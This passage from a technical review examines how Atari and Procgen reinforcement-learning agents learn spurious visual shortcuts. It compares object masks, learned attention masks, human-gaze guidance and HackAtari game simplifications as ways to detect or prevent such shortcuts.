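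With only three agents per input, one odd agent can change the result a lot. Without repeated actions, the 95 per cent interval runs from −2 to 20 for binary masks and from −1 to 20 for planes. Some of these agents probably coped with the lazy opponent while others, trained in the same way, did not. When nothing in the game is random, an agent can also lose the same rally over and over, so we may learn little more from ten games than from one. The second column is therefore probably the fairer comparison, with intervals of 16 to 18 for planes and 5 to 16 for binary masks.

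Another team's pixel agents give a further reason to prefer the second column. One of them, a C51 agent with no mask, scored 18 against the lazy opponent when the game had no repeated actions, but 1.25 when it did. A good score in the first column therefore doesn't require a mask, and it may not last once the game becomes less predictable.

### Does nearness in the picture help?

The opponent's paddle stayed on screen under all four masks, so none of them removed the shortcut. The researchers attribute the improvement to the way a masked picture preserves the spatial relations between objects. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, the two are close together in the image, which guides the network to the objects that matter. A list of coordinates contains the same positions as separate numbers, which the network has to learn to compare.

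The structure of the standard DQN network makes this plausible. Its three layers of filters respond to patches 8, 20 and 36 pixels wide. The two Pong paddles are about 65 pixels apart in the shrunken image, so no filter covers both. But a single filter can cover the ball and the agent's paddle when they are close, and it responds to that pattern in the same way at every height. To use the opponent's paddle, the network has to combine distant parts of the image in its later layers.

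A list gives the opponent's height and the ball's height as separate numbers with no spatial layout, so a network can use either equally easily. This fits the list agents' score of −21, which means they won no points in most of their games.

Nearness can explain why the masks beat the list, but not why they beat plain pixels. Plain pixels also show the ball next to the paddle, yet agents that saw them lost to the lazy opponent. Something else must explain that difference, and there are few candidates in Pong, where a mask can blank only the plain field, the walls and probably the score.

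Hiding the score cannot be enough, because the list agents presumably had no access to it either. Flicker is another possible explanation, though the object mask's performance counts against it. According to *OCAtari* (2023), its memory-based method finds blinking objects automatically, so a binary mask or a plane could include the ball in a frame where the screen doesn't show it. That would make the ball a steadier cue. But an object mask can't restore a missing ball, because it only copies pixels from the screen, and it did at least as well as a binary mask.

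The remaining possibility is that a cleaner picture makes the ball easier to learn from. Researchers could test this by training agents on screens with only the score blanked, or with only the field turned black. Without such tests, we know that masking helped in Pong but not which part of the masking helped.

We also can't conclude from the scores that the masked agents ignored the opponent. In the earlier example of an agent that aims for a weighted average of the two heights, the opponent froze 60 pixels from where the ball arrived. The agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre, so the agent could put a weight of up to 8/60, or about 0.13, on the opponent and still return the ball. The better masked agents may still have relied on the opponent by up to about this much.

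### Whether an agent needs symbols

The OCCAM researchers also disagree that an agent needs symbolic inputs, such as lists of named objects and their properties, to avoid shortcuts like this. Delfosse and colleagues had fixed their Pong agent by using such inputs to find and delete the cue. (Quentin Delfosse also co-wrote the masking papers.) The masked agents received pictures that still showed the opponent, and most of them beat it.

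The results on this test support the disagreement. The SCoBots had symbolic inputs and still took the shortcut until someone intervened, and the coordinate list did worst. But a SCoBot's decision tree showed which cue the agent used, whereas a masked agent is still a network that nobody can interpret. The masks also depended on a symbolic step, since OCAtari had to extract a list of objects from the console's memory before anything could be blanked.

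It would also be a mistake to blame the list agents' failure on symbols in general. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble lies in absolute coordinates, which give each object's position on the screen. They replace these with positions relative to one chosen object, the anchor, which in Pong is the agent's own paddle:

relative position = object's position − anchor's position

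Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100 and the ball is at 120. In absolute coordinates, this differs from a paddle at 130 and a ball at 150, so the network has to learn separately that both situations require the same move. In relative coordinates, the ball is at 20 in both cases.

The tests covered 13 Atari games, with five seeds per agent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. A small network scored 0.62 with absolute coordinates and 0.77 with relative ones. A transformer, which compares all the objects with one another, improved from 0.54 to 1.10 with the same change. Agents that learned from pixels scored 0.69.

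The change also made the transformer more robust. Derstroff and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its performance that an agent keeps in a changed game:

share kept = (score in the variation − lowest possible score) / (score in the original − lowest possible score)

Across the game variations, the transformer lost 30 per cent of its performance with absolute coordinates and 4 per cent with relative ones. By the same formula, the agents in the first column of the Pong table kept 98 per cent with object masks, 40 per cent with plain pixels and 0 per cent with the coordinate list.

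A list of objects can work well if it makes the right comparison easy. It is less clear whether relative coordinates would remove the Pong shortcut. Subtracting the agent's vertical position from each object's gives the network the distance from its paddle to the ball, but also the distance to the opponent's paddle, which the SCoBot's tree relied on.

### Colours, mazes and a straightened river

Outside Pong, the masks helped most when a variation changed only the game's appearance. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, measured without repeated actions.

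| Game | Plain pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| Riverraid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,833 | 2,932 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 168 | 435 | 426 | 384 | 264 |
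| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 555 | 352 | 531 | 526 | 108 |

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets. Changing the colours cut the pixel agents' score by 95 per cent but barely changed the masked agents' scores. This result is almost guaranteed for binary masks, class masks and planes, because they discard colour and OCAtari reads object positions from the game's memory. The recoloured game therefore produces the same input as before. A detector that worked from the screen might fail on the new colours, and the agent's score would then drop too.

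Object masks keep the objects' colours, and they protect less well than binary masks when those colours change. In Boxing, the researchers made one boxer red and the other blue. The pixel agents' score fell from 96 to −2, and the score of agents with object masks fell from 97 to 77, while agents with binary masks stayed above 96. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, agents with object masks kept about half of their original score, and agents with binary masks kept nearly all of it.

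Discarding more visual information does not always make an agent more robust. In the Amidar variation, pigs replace the warriors that chase the player, and the rules stay the same. The pixel agents were unaffected, but the agents with planes lost four-fifths of their score, probably because a pig counts as a different type of object. The plane that had always contained the enemies would then be empty, and the pigs would appear in a plane that the network had never learned to use. The swap did not affect agents with a binary mask, which makes all objects look alike.

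Masks also did little to help agents handle changes to the rules. When all the cars in Freeway are parked out of the way, the chicken only has to walk across the road, yet agents with object or binary masks scored 0 and pixel agents scored 7. The four-page paper adds a Boxing variation in which the two boxers switch positions. Scores fell from 93 to −6 with object masks and from 91 to 57 with pixels, though the standard deviations of 48 and 41 are too large to rank the two. In Boxing, the longer preprint tested only colour changes.

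The largest improvement in ordinary play came in Ms. Pac-Man, where object masks raised the score from 3,174 to 5,880 and planes raised it to 7,188. The masks hide the maze walls, but no agent got past the first maze in training, so the walls were the same in every frame. An agent could learn where they were from which moves worked, and a picture without them has less to distract from the ghosts. Binary masks raised the score less than object masks did, perhaps because they also hide the ghosts' colours.

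This knowledge of the walls was useless in the second maze, where the masked agents could not see that anything had changed. The pixel agents could see the new walls and did even worse. They had presumably memorized the first maze too, since nothing in training required them to connect the drawn walls with blocked moves. The Ms. Pac-Man results therefore show that agents memorize a maze, but not that the mask caused them to.

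### How hiding the banks creates a shortcut

Riverraid is the clearer case because the pixel agents did not depend on its original layout. The researchers replaced the river, which normally bends, splits and changes width, with a straight channel of constant width. The pixel agents' score fell to 6,689, but the interval of 5,086 to 7,879 just includes their original score. With repeated actions, they scored slightly higher on the straight river than on the normal one (8,104 against 7,888). A DQN agent that learned from pixels improved from 8,987 to 13,066, so a straight river is evidently no harder for an agent that can see it.

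The masked agents' scores fell from about 8,000 to between 2,700 and 2,900, with or without repeated actions. The mask blanks the river banks because they count as background, but hitting a bank still destroys the jet.

The agents could play well in training without seeing the riverbanks because the river takes the same course every time. Suppose it always bends left just after two ships and a helicopter. An agent that cannot see the bend will crash there at first, but it can learn to steer left when those three objects appear. After enough crashes, it has in effect memorized where the banks are relative to the visible objects. On a straight river, the same objects may still appear, but steering left takes the jet into the bank.

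The policy's use of the ships as landmarks is a shortcut, like using the clock to time jumps in Sonic, because the ships predict the right move only if the course never changes. Here, however, the mask caused the shortcut by removing the banks, a better cue that was available to the pixel agents, and leaving only the ships. In Song and colleagues' model, a mask should remove the decoration g_θ(s) and keep f(s), the part that matters to the game. The banks belong to f(s), so the mask should have kept them.

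This account is an inference from the scores, but the preprint gives the same general explanation, that an agent can learn the river by playing, so a new layout can hurt its performance badly. The similar scores of all four masks also fit this account. If every mask hides the banks, agents should tend to crash at the same few places whatever the remaining objects look like. A more direct test would be to keep the original river and move the ships. A masked agent that uses the ships as landmarks should then crash even on the river it trained on.

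Scores on the original game did not reveal the problem, since all four kinds of masked agent scored slightly higher than the pixel agents on the normal river. The preprint also compared different amounts of detail in Ms. Pac-Man, Riverraid and Skiing, and found that removing the maze, the river or the skier's direction reduced performance only slightly in the original games. In Skiing, this may also hold beyond the original game, because a stack of frames shows the skier's movement, which is reliably connected to the hidden direction and lets the network recover it.

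One could treat the banks as another object with its own plane, but someone would first have to notice that the banks matter. Object masking was supposed to make such game-specific knowledge unnecessary.

### What changed in the 2026 article

In the journal article, Blüml and colleagues again report that object channels, which the preprint called planes, make agents substantially more robust to changes they never saw in training. The network still needs no redesign, because the channels line up with the original picture.

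The article makes two of the preprint's claims more narrowly. The preprint presented masking as a general idea and said that the particular mask was not the point, whereas the article is about channels. The Pong scores with repeated actions support that choice, but the pigs in Amidar show a drawback it can have. The preprint also described ordinary play as similar to or better than play from pixels, while the article calls it "competitive". The preprint's figures would mostly justify the stronger wording for planes, but they fit the weaker wording better for object masks, which scored 876 in Bank Heist, compared with 1,177 for plain pixels.

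The preprint argued that agents do better when irrelevant detail never reaches the network, but the article reports that agents given both the channels and the raw pixels are more robust, and learn from less experience, than agents given pixels alone. Some of the benefit therefore does not require blanking the background, much as the shooter experiments had suggested in 2018. This does not reverse the earlier results, because the comparison is with agents given only pixels, not with agents given only channels.

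The combination could help in Riverraid because the banks would be visible again. However, the colours and probably the score digits would also be visible, and a network could rely on them as easily as before. The two Riverraid variations would be a demanding test because the agent would have to use the raw pixels to follow a straightened river but not depend on them when the colours change.

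## Masks learned by the agent or taken from human players

The object masks in the previous section hid the river banks in Riverraid because the detector did not classify them as objects. An agent can instead learn what to hide while it learns to play. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) builds a learned mask into the network that chooses the actions. The mask raised scores on unseen levels in all ten games tested. A learned mask needs no list of objects, but the game's reward may not train it to hide misleading cues.

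### How a mask acts on attention weights

The policy uses attention, the central mechanism in large language models. An ordinary image network first turns the screen into a grid of patches, each described by a list of features and its position. An attention layer then updates each patch with information from the others. The network scores each pair of patches, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the total. The resulting attention weights add up to 1 and set how much each patch contributes.

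Suppose the player's patch gathers information from an enemy, a cloud and a wall, and the exponentials are 4, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The mask multiplies each exponential by 1 or 0 before the division. If the mask is 0 for the cloud, the weights become 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and the player's patch receives nothing from the cloud in that layer.

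The network draws each entry of the mask at random, with a probability it has learned:

P(Mᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ + β)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers that the network computes from patches i and j just for the mask. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how many connections are open when training starts.

Closing one connection does not fully hide a patch, because its information can still reach the output through other patches in later layers. Horsch and colleagues therefore count the open paths through the whole network. If N paths are open out of a possible μ, training adds a penalty of

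(α − N/μ)²

where α is the fraction that should stay open, 0.05 in the main experiments. With a quarter of the paths open, the penalty is (0.05 − 0.25)² = 0.04. It falls to zero at 5 per cent and rises again below that, so the agent has no incentive to close everything. The penalty controls only how many paths stay open. Which ones stay open depends on the reward.

### Why a separate mask network may fail on new screens

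Many earlier methods use a separate network that takes the whole screen s as input and produces a mask M(s), with one brightness factor per pixel. The policy then receives M(s) ⊙ s, the screen multiplied by the mask. Horsch and colleagues point out that this mask network is also trained on a limited set of levels. Any pixel can affect any part of the mask, so an unfamiliar background might darken the player's figure. The policy would then fail even if it could handle a correctly masked screen.

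In this design, each entry of the first layer's mask depends on only two patches. If the player and an enemy look the same and are in the same places, the connection between them is about as likely to open whatever the rest of the screen shows. Later layers combine information from more patches, but only through connections that are still open. Closing connections should therefore make both the mask and the policy more reliable.

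The researchers illustrate this with attention maps from the game dodgeball. On a training level, an agent with a separate pixel mask attended mostly to the area around its own figure. On an unseen level, it also attended to areas with no obvious meaning. These maps cover only one pair of screens, so the scores are better evidence.

### Scores on unseen Procgen levels

Horsch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on 100 others, with ten runs per design. The table gives average scores on unseen levels for six of the ten games, with scores on the training levels in brackets.

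| Game | Plain image network | Attention, no mask | Attention, pixel mask | Attention, sparse mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigfish | 2.35 (9.73) | 11.32 (14.42) | 11.96 (15.75) | 21.61 (26.51) |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 (6.90) | 3.85 (5.33) | 4.86 (6.81) | 10.95 (13.24) |
| Chaser | 6.12 (7.80) | 2.71 (3.19) | 2.25 (2.26) | 8.73 (9.33) |
| Heist | 1.98 (7.41) | 2.62 (6.46) | 2.74 (5.51) | 4.12 (8.36) |
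| Maze | 4.69 (9.26) | 4.88 (5.78) | 4.49 (6.34) | 5.41 (9.77) |
| CoinRun | 8.92 (9.78) | 8.42 (9.68) | 8.21 (9.32) | 8.84 (9.51) |

Compared with attention alone, the separate pixel mask raised the unseen score in four of the ten games and lowered it in six. The sparse mask helped most in games like dodgeball, where a player mainly reacts to what is nearby. It helped much less in maze, where a player needs to see most of the picture to choose a route. When the researchers varied α, every level of sparsity they tried improved results in dodgeball but made little difference in maze.

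The training scores suggest that much of the gain comes from learning the games better, rather than from ignoring cues that fail on new levels. Compared with unmasked attention, the sparse mask widened the gap between training and unseen scores in eight of the ten games. A gap can widen simply because all the scores are higher, and in dodgeball the unseen score rose from 72 to 83 per cent of the training score. But in maze it fell from 84 to 55 per cent. The masked agents nearly mastered the training mazes but did only slightly better on new ones than those with unmasked attention, so a sparse mask does not prevent memorization.

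Some of these scores are also close to chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that random button presses average 3.15 on unseen heist levels, which is higher than the scores of three of the four designs. The comparison is rough because scores depend on how the agent chooses actions from its policy's probabilities during testing. In miner, another Procgen game, random play scored 1.17, while Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 when they drew actions according to those probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action.

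### Two earlier methods for control tasks

The pixel mask in that comparison follows the design in *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024). Its agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. *MaDi* adds a third network, the Masker, which dims each pixel by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 before the actor and critic receive the image. The Masker increases the agent's size by only 0.2 per cent.

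The Masker has no training objective of its own. It is trained to reduce the critic's error, which discourages it from dimming pixels the critic needs. But the critic can learn to ignore useless pixels by itself, so dimming them does little to reduce the error. Grooten and colleagues therefore used data augmentation, blending stored frames half-and-half with random photographs. The same moment then appeared against many backgrounds while its correct value stayed the same, so dimming the background made that value easier for the critic to predict.

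They trained agents on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk, with a plain background. They then tested the agents with videos playing behind the scene. On the harder set of videos, the average reward over six tasks was:

| | No augmentation | Augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Learned mask | 183 | 664 |

The mask achieved almost nothing without augmentation. When combined with augmentation, it added 183 points on average, though it slightly lowered the score on one walking task. Grooten and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that moves its camera towards a red dot on a monitor. With videos playing on the monitor, the arm earned a reward of 0.74 per step near the end of each attempt with the mask and 0.47 with augmentation alone.

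Two years earlier, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, had used an agent's own saliency maps to train it. Their method computes a gradient-based map for the value estimate Q, keeps only the most salient pixels, and penalizes the network by

(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

Here M is 1 at the salient pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the estimate is 10 on the full picture and 7 on the masked one, the penalty is 9. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on the hidden pixels. A second objective trains the network to predict its own saliency mask from an augmented version of the picture. The mask is used only in training, and the agent still receives the full picture when it plays.

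On five control tasks with the harder videos, a standard agent averaged 126. The penalty alone raised this to 362, the prediction task alone to 375, and both together to 747. Scores on the ordinary background also rose, from 543 to 938, so here too some of the benefit came from better learning.

The saliency-guided method's lead over its rivals is less certain. On the easier videos, Bertoin and colleagues reported an average of 906 for it and 836 for SVEA, the augmentation-only method that MaDi builds on. Grooten and colleagues, who used one more task, got 778 for the saliency-guided agent and 845 for SVEA. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the saliency-guided method finds the relevant regions in original pictures but is more limited on altered ones, much as Horsch and colleagues would expect.

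Both methods were developed mainly on simulated control tasks, where the plain training background gave no hint about the right action. The tests therefore measured resistance to distraction and included nothing like a score display or clock that had helped the agent in training.

### Masks derived from human Atari play

Masks can also come from people, who usually know what matters in a game before they start. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) used recordings of four people playing six Atari games: Enduro, Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man, Riverraid, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The recordings covered about three to six hours of play per game.

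First, a compression network turned each stack of frames into a 21-by-21 grid of features. A second network then produced a mask over the grid, and a third, trained together with the second, predicted the player's move from what the mask kept. To discourage half-hidden cells, the researchers filled in the hidden parts with unimportant features from another screen chosen at random. A half-hidden cell would therefore mix real and misleading information, so the mask values moved towards 0 or 1. A further objective limited how much of the grid the mask could keep.

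Krauss and Yairi then trained DQN-style agents on the masked features, using the mask in both training and testing. The mask kept 16 per cent of the features on average. They compared it with its inverse, which kept the other 84 per cent, and with a mask that kept 16 per cent based on where players tend to look. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0 and an unmasked agent was 1.

The derived mask averaged 1.10, compared with 0.68 for its inverse and 0.52 for the gaze-based mask. So the derived mask clearly kept more of what an agent needs than either alternative. Its advantage over no mask was not statistically significant (p = 0.238), and each game had only three runs.

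| Game | Score with the derived mask |
| --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.69 |
| Riverraid | 1.17 |
| Space Invaders | 1.10 |
| Freeway | 0.99 |
| Seaquest | 0.86 |
| Enduro | 0.79 |

Masking hurt performance in Enduro and Seaquest and made almost no difference in Freeway. Without Ms. Pac-Man, the average would be 0.98. Even the gain in Riverraid is doubtful, because the masked agent scored below the unmasked one during training and above it only in the final tests.

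The gaze-based mask probably did badly because people use things they see without looking at them directly. In Enduro, a racing game, players mostly look at the distant road. The derived mask also kept the player's own car, which players can follow out of the corner of the eye.

These results do not show whether human masks remove shortcuts, because Krauss and Yairi switched off the score displays and other interface elements before making the masks and tested the agents only on the original games. A derived mask might also omit something important. In their Riverraid example, the mask derived from a trained agent's play included the riverbanks, while the human mask focused on moving objects. If human masks usually leave out the banks, they could create the same problem as the object masks did.

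### When the reward favours the wrong cue

The main objection to learned masks is that a mask trained on the game's reward may keep the cue it should remove, because that cue helps in training. Song and colleagues trained a Sonic agent that reached the target training reward while seeing only the scoreboard, so a mask that showed only the scoreboard would have looked successful in training.

The two-input example from the Sonic section shows why the reward cannot settle the matter. The agent there observes s and ws, where w is 1 in training, and the right action is −s. Now let it multiply the second input by a learned mask m, so that its action is

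as + bm(ws) = (a + bmw)s

When w = 1, any agent with a + bm = −1 plays perfectly. This includes an agent with a = −1 and m = 0, which hides the misleading input, and one with a = 0, b = −1 and m = 1, which relies on it entirely. Penalizing the agent for using both inputs would encourage it to drop one, but not necessarily the misleading one.

Horsch and colleagues' sparsity target could even favour a shortcut. A clock fills only a few patches, so reading it takes few paths, while following several obstacles may take many. Horsch and colleagues expect that too much sparsity would push the policy back towards small details that do not carry over to new levels.

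In the MaDi paper, Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that could change without affecting either the best policy or the correct value. The score in Pong is not a distraction by this definition, because the correct value depends on how close the game is to ending. Training the Masker on the critic's error therefore favors keeping the digits visible, and the actor receives the same masked image.

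Saliency-guided training could reinforce a shortcut in a similar way. If the clock is among the most salient pixels early on, the penalty teaches the agent to depend on it more. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the first saliency maps are reasonably good. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains attention for robot tasks on the related assumption that when similar situations lead to different returns, whatever differs between the situations is likely to be relevant. That could easily be a displayed score.

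One answer is to train on varied levels, as Horsch and colleagues did. In the example, adding a level with w = −1 leaves only policies with bm = 0 playing perfectly, so hiding the misleading input does not reduce performance. But the variation has to affect the cue. The CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used varied in layout but not in the coin's position, so the agents still learned to run to the right-hand end. The ordinary CoinRun test also keeps the coin there, so we cannot tell from the sparse mask's score of 8.84 whether its agent had this habit.

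It is hard to know beforehand how much variation is enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the level. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position within a region in the top right corner, and agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

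Augmentation has the same limit. The MaDi results are good evidence that it helps a mask remove uninformative backgrounds, but blending a frame with a photograph leaves a clock faintly readable, just as it leaves the walking figure visible, so the clock would still help the critic. Replacing the clock's digits with random ones would break the link, but somebody would first have to suspect the clock. Two 2026 papers, *When Listening Becomes Easier*, by Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, also aim to remove the influence of misleading visual cues, such as the camera's viewpoint, from robot policies.

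Data from human players can help an agent ignore a spurious cue without anyone having to identify the cue. It also does not require an expert to label new screens, as de Haan and colleagues did when they chose masks by querying one. The best evidence comes from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who recorded players' eye movements in 15 Atari games. Their method, GABRIL, adds a penalty to behavioural cloning when activity in the network's last image layer does not match a heat map of where the player looked. The agent needs no eye tracking after training.

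With the player's last action drawn on the screen, GABRIL beat plain cloning in 14 of the 15 games, by 27.1 per cent on average. Without the drawn action, the average gain was 13.0 per cent. This difference suggests that gaze helped counter the effect of the drawn action, though only partly. In Demon Attack, GABRIL scored 437 with the drawn action, below the 734 that plain cloning scored without it.

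The way a method uses gaze seems to matter. GABRIL guides the network but leaves the whole screen available, which may be why it helped while Krauss and Yairi's gaze-based mask did badly. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method that penalizes a network for ignoring places where the player looked. Saran and colleagues reported that it eased causal confusion, but in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests with the action drawn on the screen, it improved on plain cloning by only 0.8 per cent on average. A network can avoid the penalty by attending to the places where the player looked while still reading the number in the corner.

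The action drawn on GABRIL's recordings was also an easy cue for gaze to exclude. The researchers seem to have added it afterwards, so the players would never have seen it. Players do sometimes look at a real score or clock, which makes those cues harder to exclude. Gaze helps even less with an object that players need to watch. In Pong, for example, a heat map might highlight the opponent's paddle, but it could not teach the network to use the paddle for aiming and not for finding the ball.

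## Making games easier: tests across many Atari titles

Most of the experiments so far started from a suspected cue, such as the scoreboard or the opponent's paddle. In a 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues instead changed many Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and looked for trained agents that got worse. They used HackAtari, the collection of memory edits that includes lazy-enemy Pong. By then it held more than 224 variations, and they tested about 30 of them, from 17 games.

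### The argument from simplification

Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions of a game, where a drop in score is ambiguous because people would do worse too. An easier version removes that ambiguity. Someone who can cross a busy road can also cross one where the traffic has stopped. If an agent can't, it didn't learn how to cross a road when it trained in traffic. Blüml and colleagues go further and conclude that such agents rely on shortcuts, "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons".

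Three of their variations show the idea:

- In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic, and a collision knocks it back. The variation stops all the cars.
- In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts.
- In Space Invaders, shields protect the player's cannon. The variations move them one or three pixels to the right, which players often don't notice.

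The table gives average scores, excluding the best and worst quarters of the agents' games. It omits C51, for which no Space Invaders agent was available.

| Player | Freeway | Cars stopped | Kangaroo | No dangers | Space Invaders | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 9,669 | 19 | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 14,269 | 15 | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
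| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 13,588 | 81 | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| PPO | 31 | 7.6 | 13,525 | 0 | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 6,244 | 0 | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |
| People | 18 | 36 | 460 | 2,431 | 238 | – | 287 |

Moving the shields by one pixel cut DQN's score by about two-thirds but did not hurt PPO or i-DQN. That shift is only about half a pixel in the shrunken image that the network receives. The exact size of DQN's drop is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for its original score runs from 2,305 to 7,020.

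### Measuring performance change

Scores in different games aren't comparable, so Blüml and colleagues calculate a relative change. Let S be a player's score and R the score of random play, each measured in both versions of the game:

performance change = [(S_variation − R_variation) − (S_original − R_original)] / |S_original − R_original|

In Freeway, random play scores 0 in the original and 0.53 with the cars stopped. People went from 17.74 to 35.83, so their performance change is

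[(35.83 − 0.53) − (17.74 − 0)] / 17.74 = 0.99

or a gain of 99 per cent. DQN went from 27 to 0, which gives (−0.53 − 27)/27, or −102 per cent. A change of −100 per cent means that the agent has become no better than random play.

Subtracting the random score corrects for points that a variation gives any player, but not for an increase in what each success is worth. In Asterix, replacing the hero with his friend Obelix raised the random score from 219 to 2,063, so the variation evidently offers more points. People's scores rose fifteenfold, but much of that increase is probably due to the change in scoring.

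The formula also gives odd results for players who do worse than random. People averaged −2.75 in ordinary Boxing and −0.93 when their boxer was red, while random play scored 1.50 and 1.06. That counts as a 53 per cent improvement, although people lost on average both times.

### The human comparison

Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a score-based bonus of up to £3. The researchers excluded people who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. They give the final number as 128 when describing the exclusions but as 134 in one passage of the results, and do not explain the difference.

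People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their performance fell by about 5 per cent in Bank Heist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars but gives a larger reward for each robbery. It fell by about 37 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. The researchers suggest that players were tired, or had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. The performance of the five kinds of pixel agent tested on Ms. Pac-Man fell by between 67 and 98 per cent.

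The order of play favoured the variations, because everyone had practised for at least 25 minutes before reaching them. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. People could also keep learning while they played the variation, whereas the agents' weights were fixed, so it would have been fairer to compare the agents with each person's first attempt at the variation.

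These problems make the size of the human gains unreliable, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the variations are no harder for people. That claim would be believable without any human data for a road without moving traffic.

### Losses across the agents

All six kinds of pixel agent lost much of their performance in most of the 15 games. IMPALA did best, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. One of the 10 is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss because the score from random play rose more, from 63 in the original game to 90 in the variation. In the other five games, IMPALA improved or lost less than a third of its performance.

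Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels, including the masked agents from the OCCAM work and the SCoBots. All of them trained with PPO, though the masked agents had a fifth as much training as the pixel agents. Each cell below gives the score in the original game, then in the variation.

| Variation | Pixels | Binary masks | Planes | Coordinate list | SCoBots |
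| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 31 → 31 | 30 → 30 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 525 → 535 | 527 → 510 | 357 → 301 | 116 → 116 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
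| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 732 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |

The first two variations change only how the game looks. They barely affect the object-based agents, mostly because those agents' inputs contain little or no colour. The other four change how the game behaves, and both the object-based agents and the pixel agents mostly fail on them.

The SCoBots are a partial exception. They lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games, and they did better with the cars stopped than in traffic. But they played some of the original games poorly, scoring 293 in Seaquest compared with 1,836 for the pixel agents. They scored well in lazy-enemy Pong, at 17, possibly because the opponent had already been removed from the inputs of these versions of the agents.

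### What a collapse can mean

In Kangaroo, the agents had a good reason to ignore the joey. The first *HackAtari* study (Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that fighting monkeys earned 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey, which is the goal in the game's manual. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has nothing to do once they are gone. Its failure shows that it was rewarded for something other than the rescue, but isn't evidence that it misread the screen. Seaquest is similar, because agents mostly learn to shoot enemies. People scored more without the enemies, presumably by rescuing divers.

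When the source of points is still there, an agent's score could collapse for at least three reasons. The agent may have relied on a spurious feature, the screen may look unfamiliar, or the agent may have learned a routine that fits only the old timing. Some of the variations help distinguish these reasons.

Colour changes are the simplest case because the rules and movements stay the same. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the researchers made the paddle and ball red, but it was 413 when they made the bricks red. A red paddle and ball make the game no harder for people, but the agent probably no longer recognized them. Since these are the objects a player should watch, the failure does not necessarily mean that the agent had relied on the wrong ones.

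Two variations of StarGunner, a space shooter, change the mountains in its scenery. Removing the mountains cut i-DQN's score from 55,411 to 9,726. When the mountains stayed on screen but no longer moved with the player's flight, it scored 53,965. An agent that used the passing mountains to track its progress should have failed in both versions. The absence of the mountains seems to have caused the drop, though M-DQN and IMPALA were hardly affected by it.

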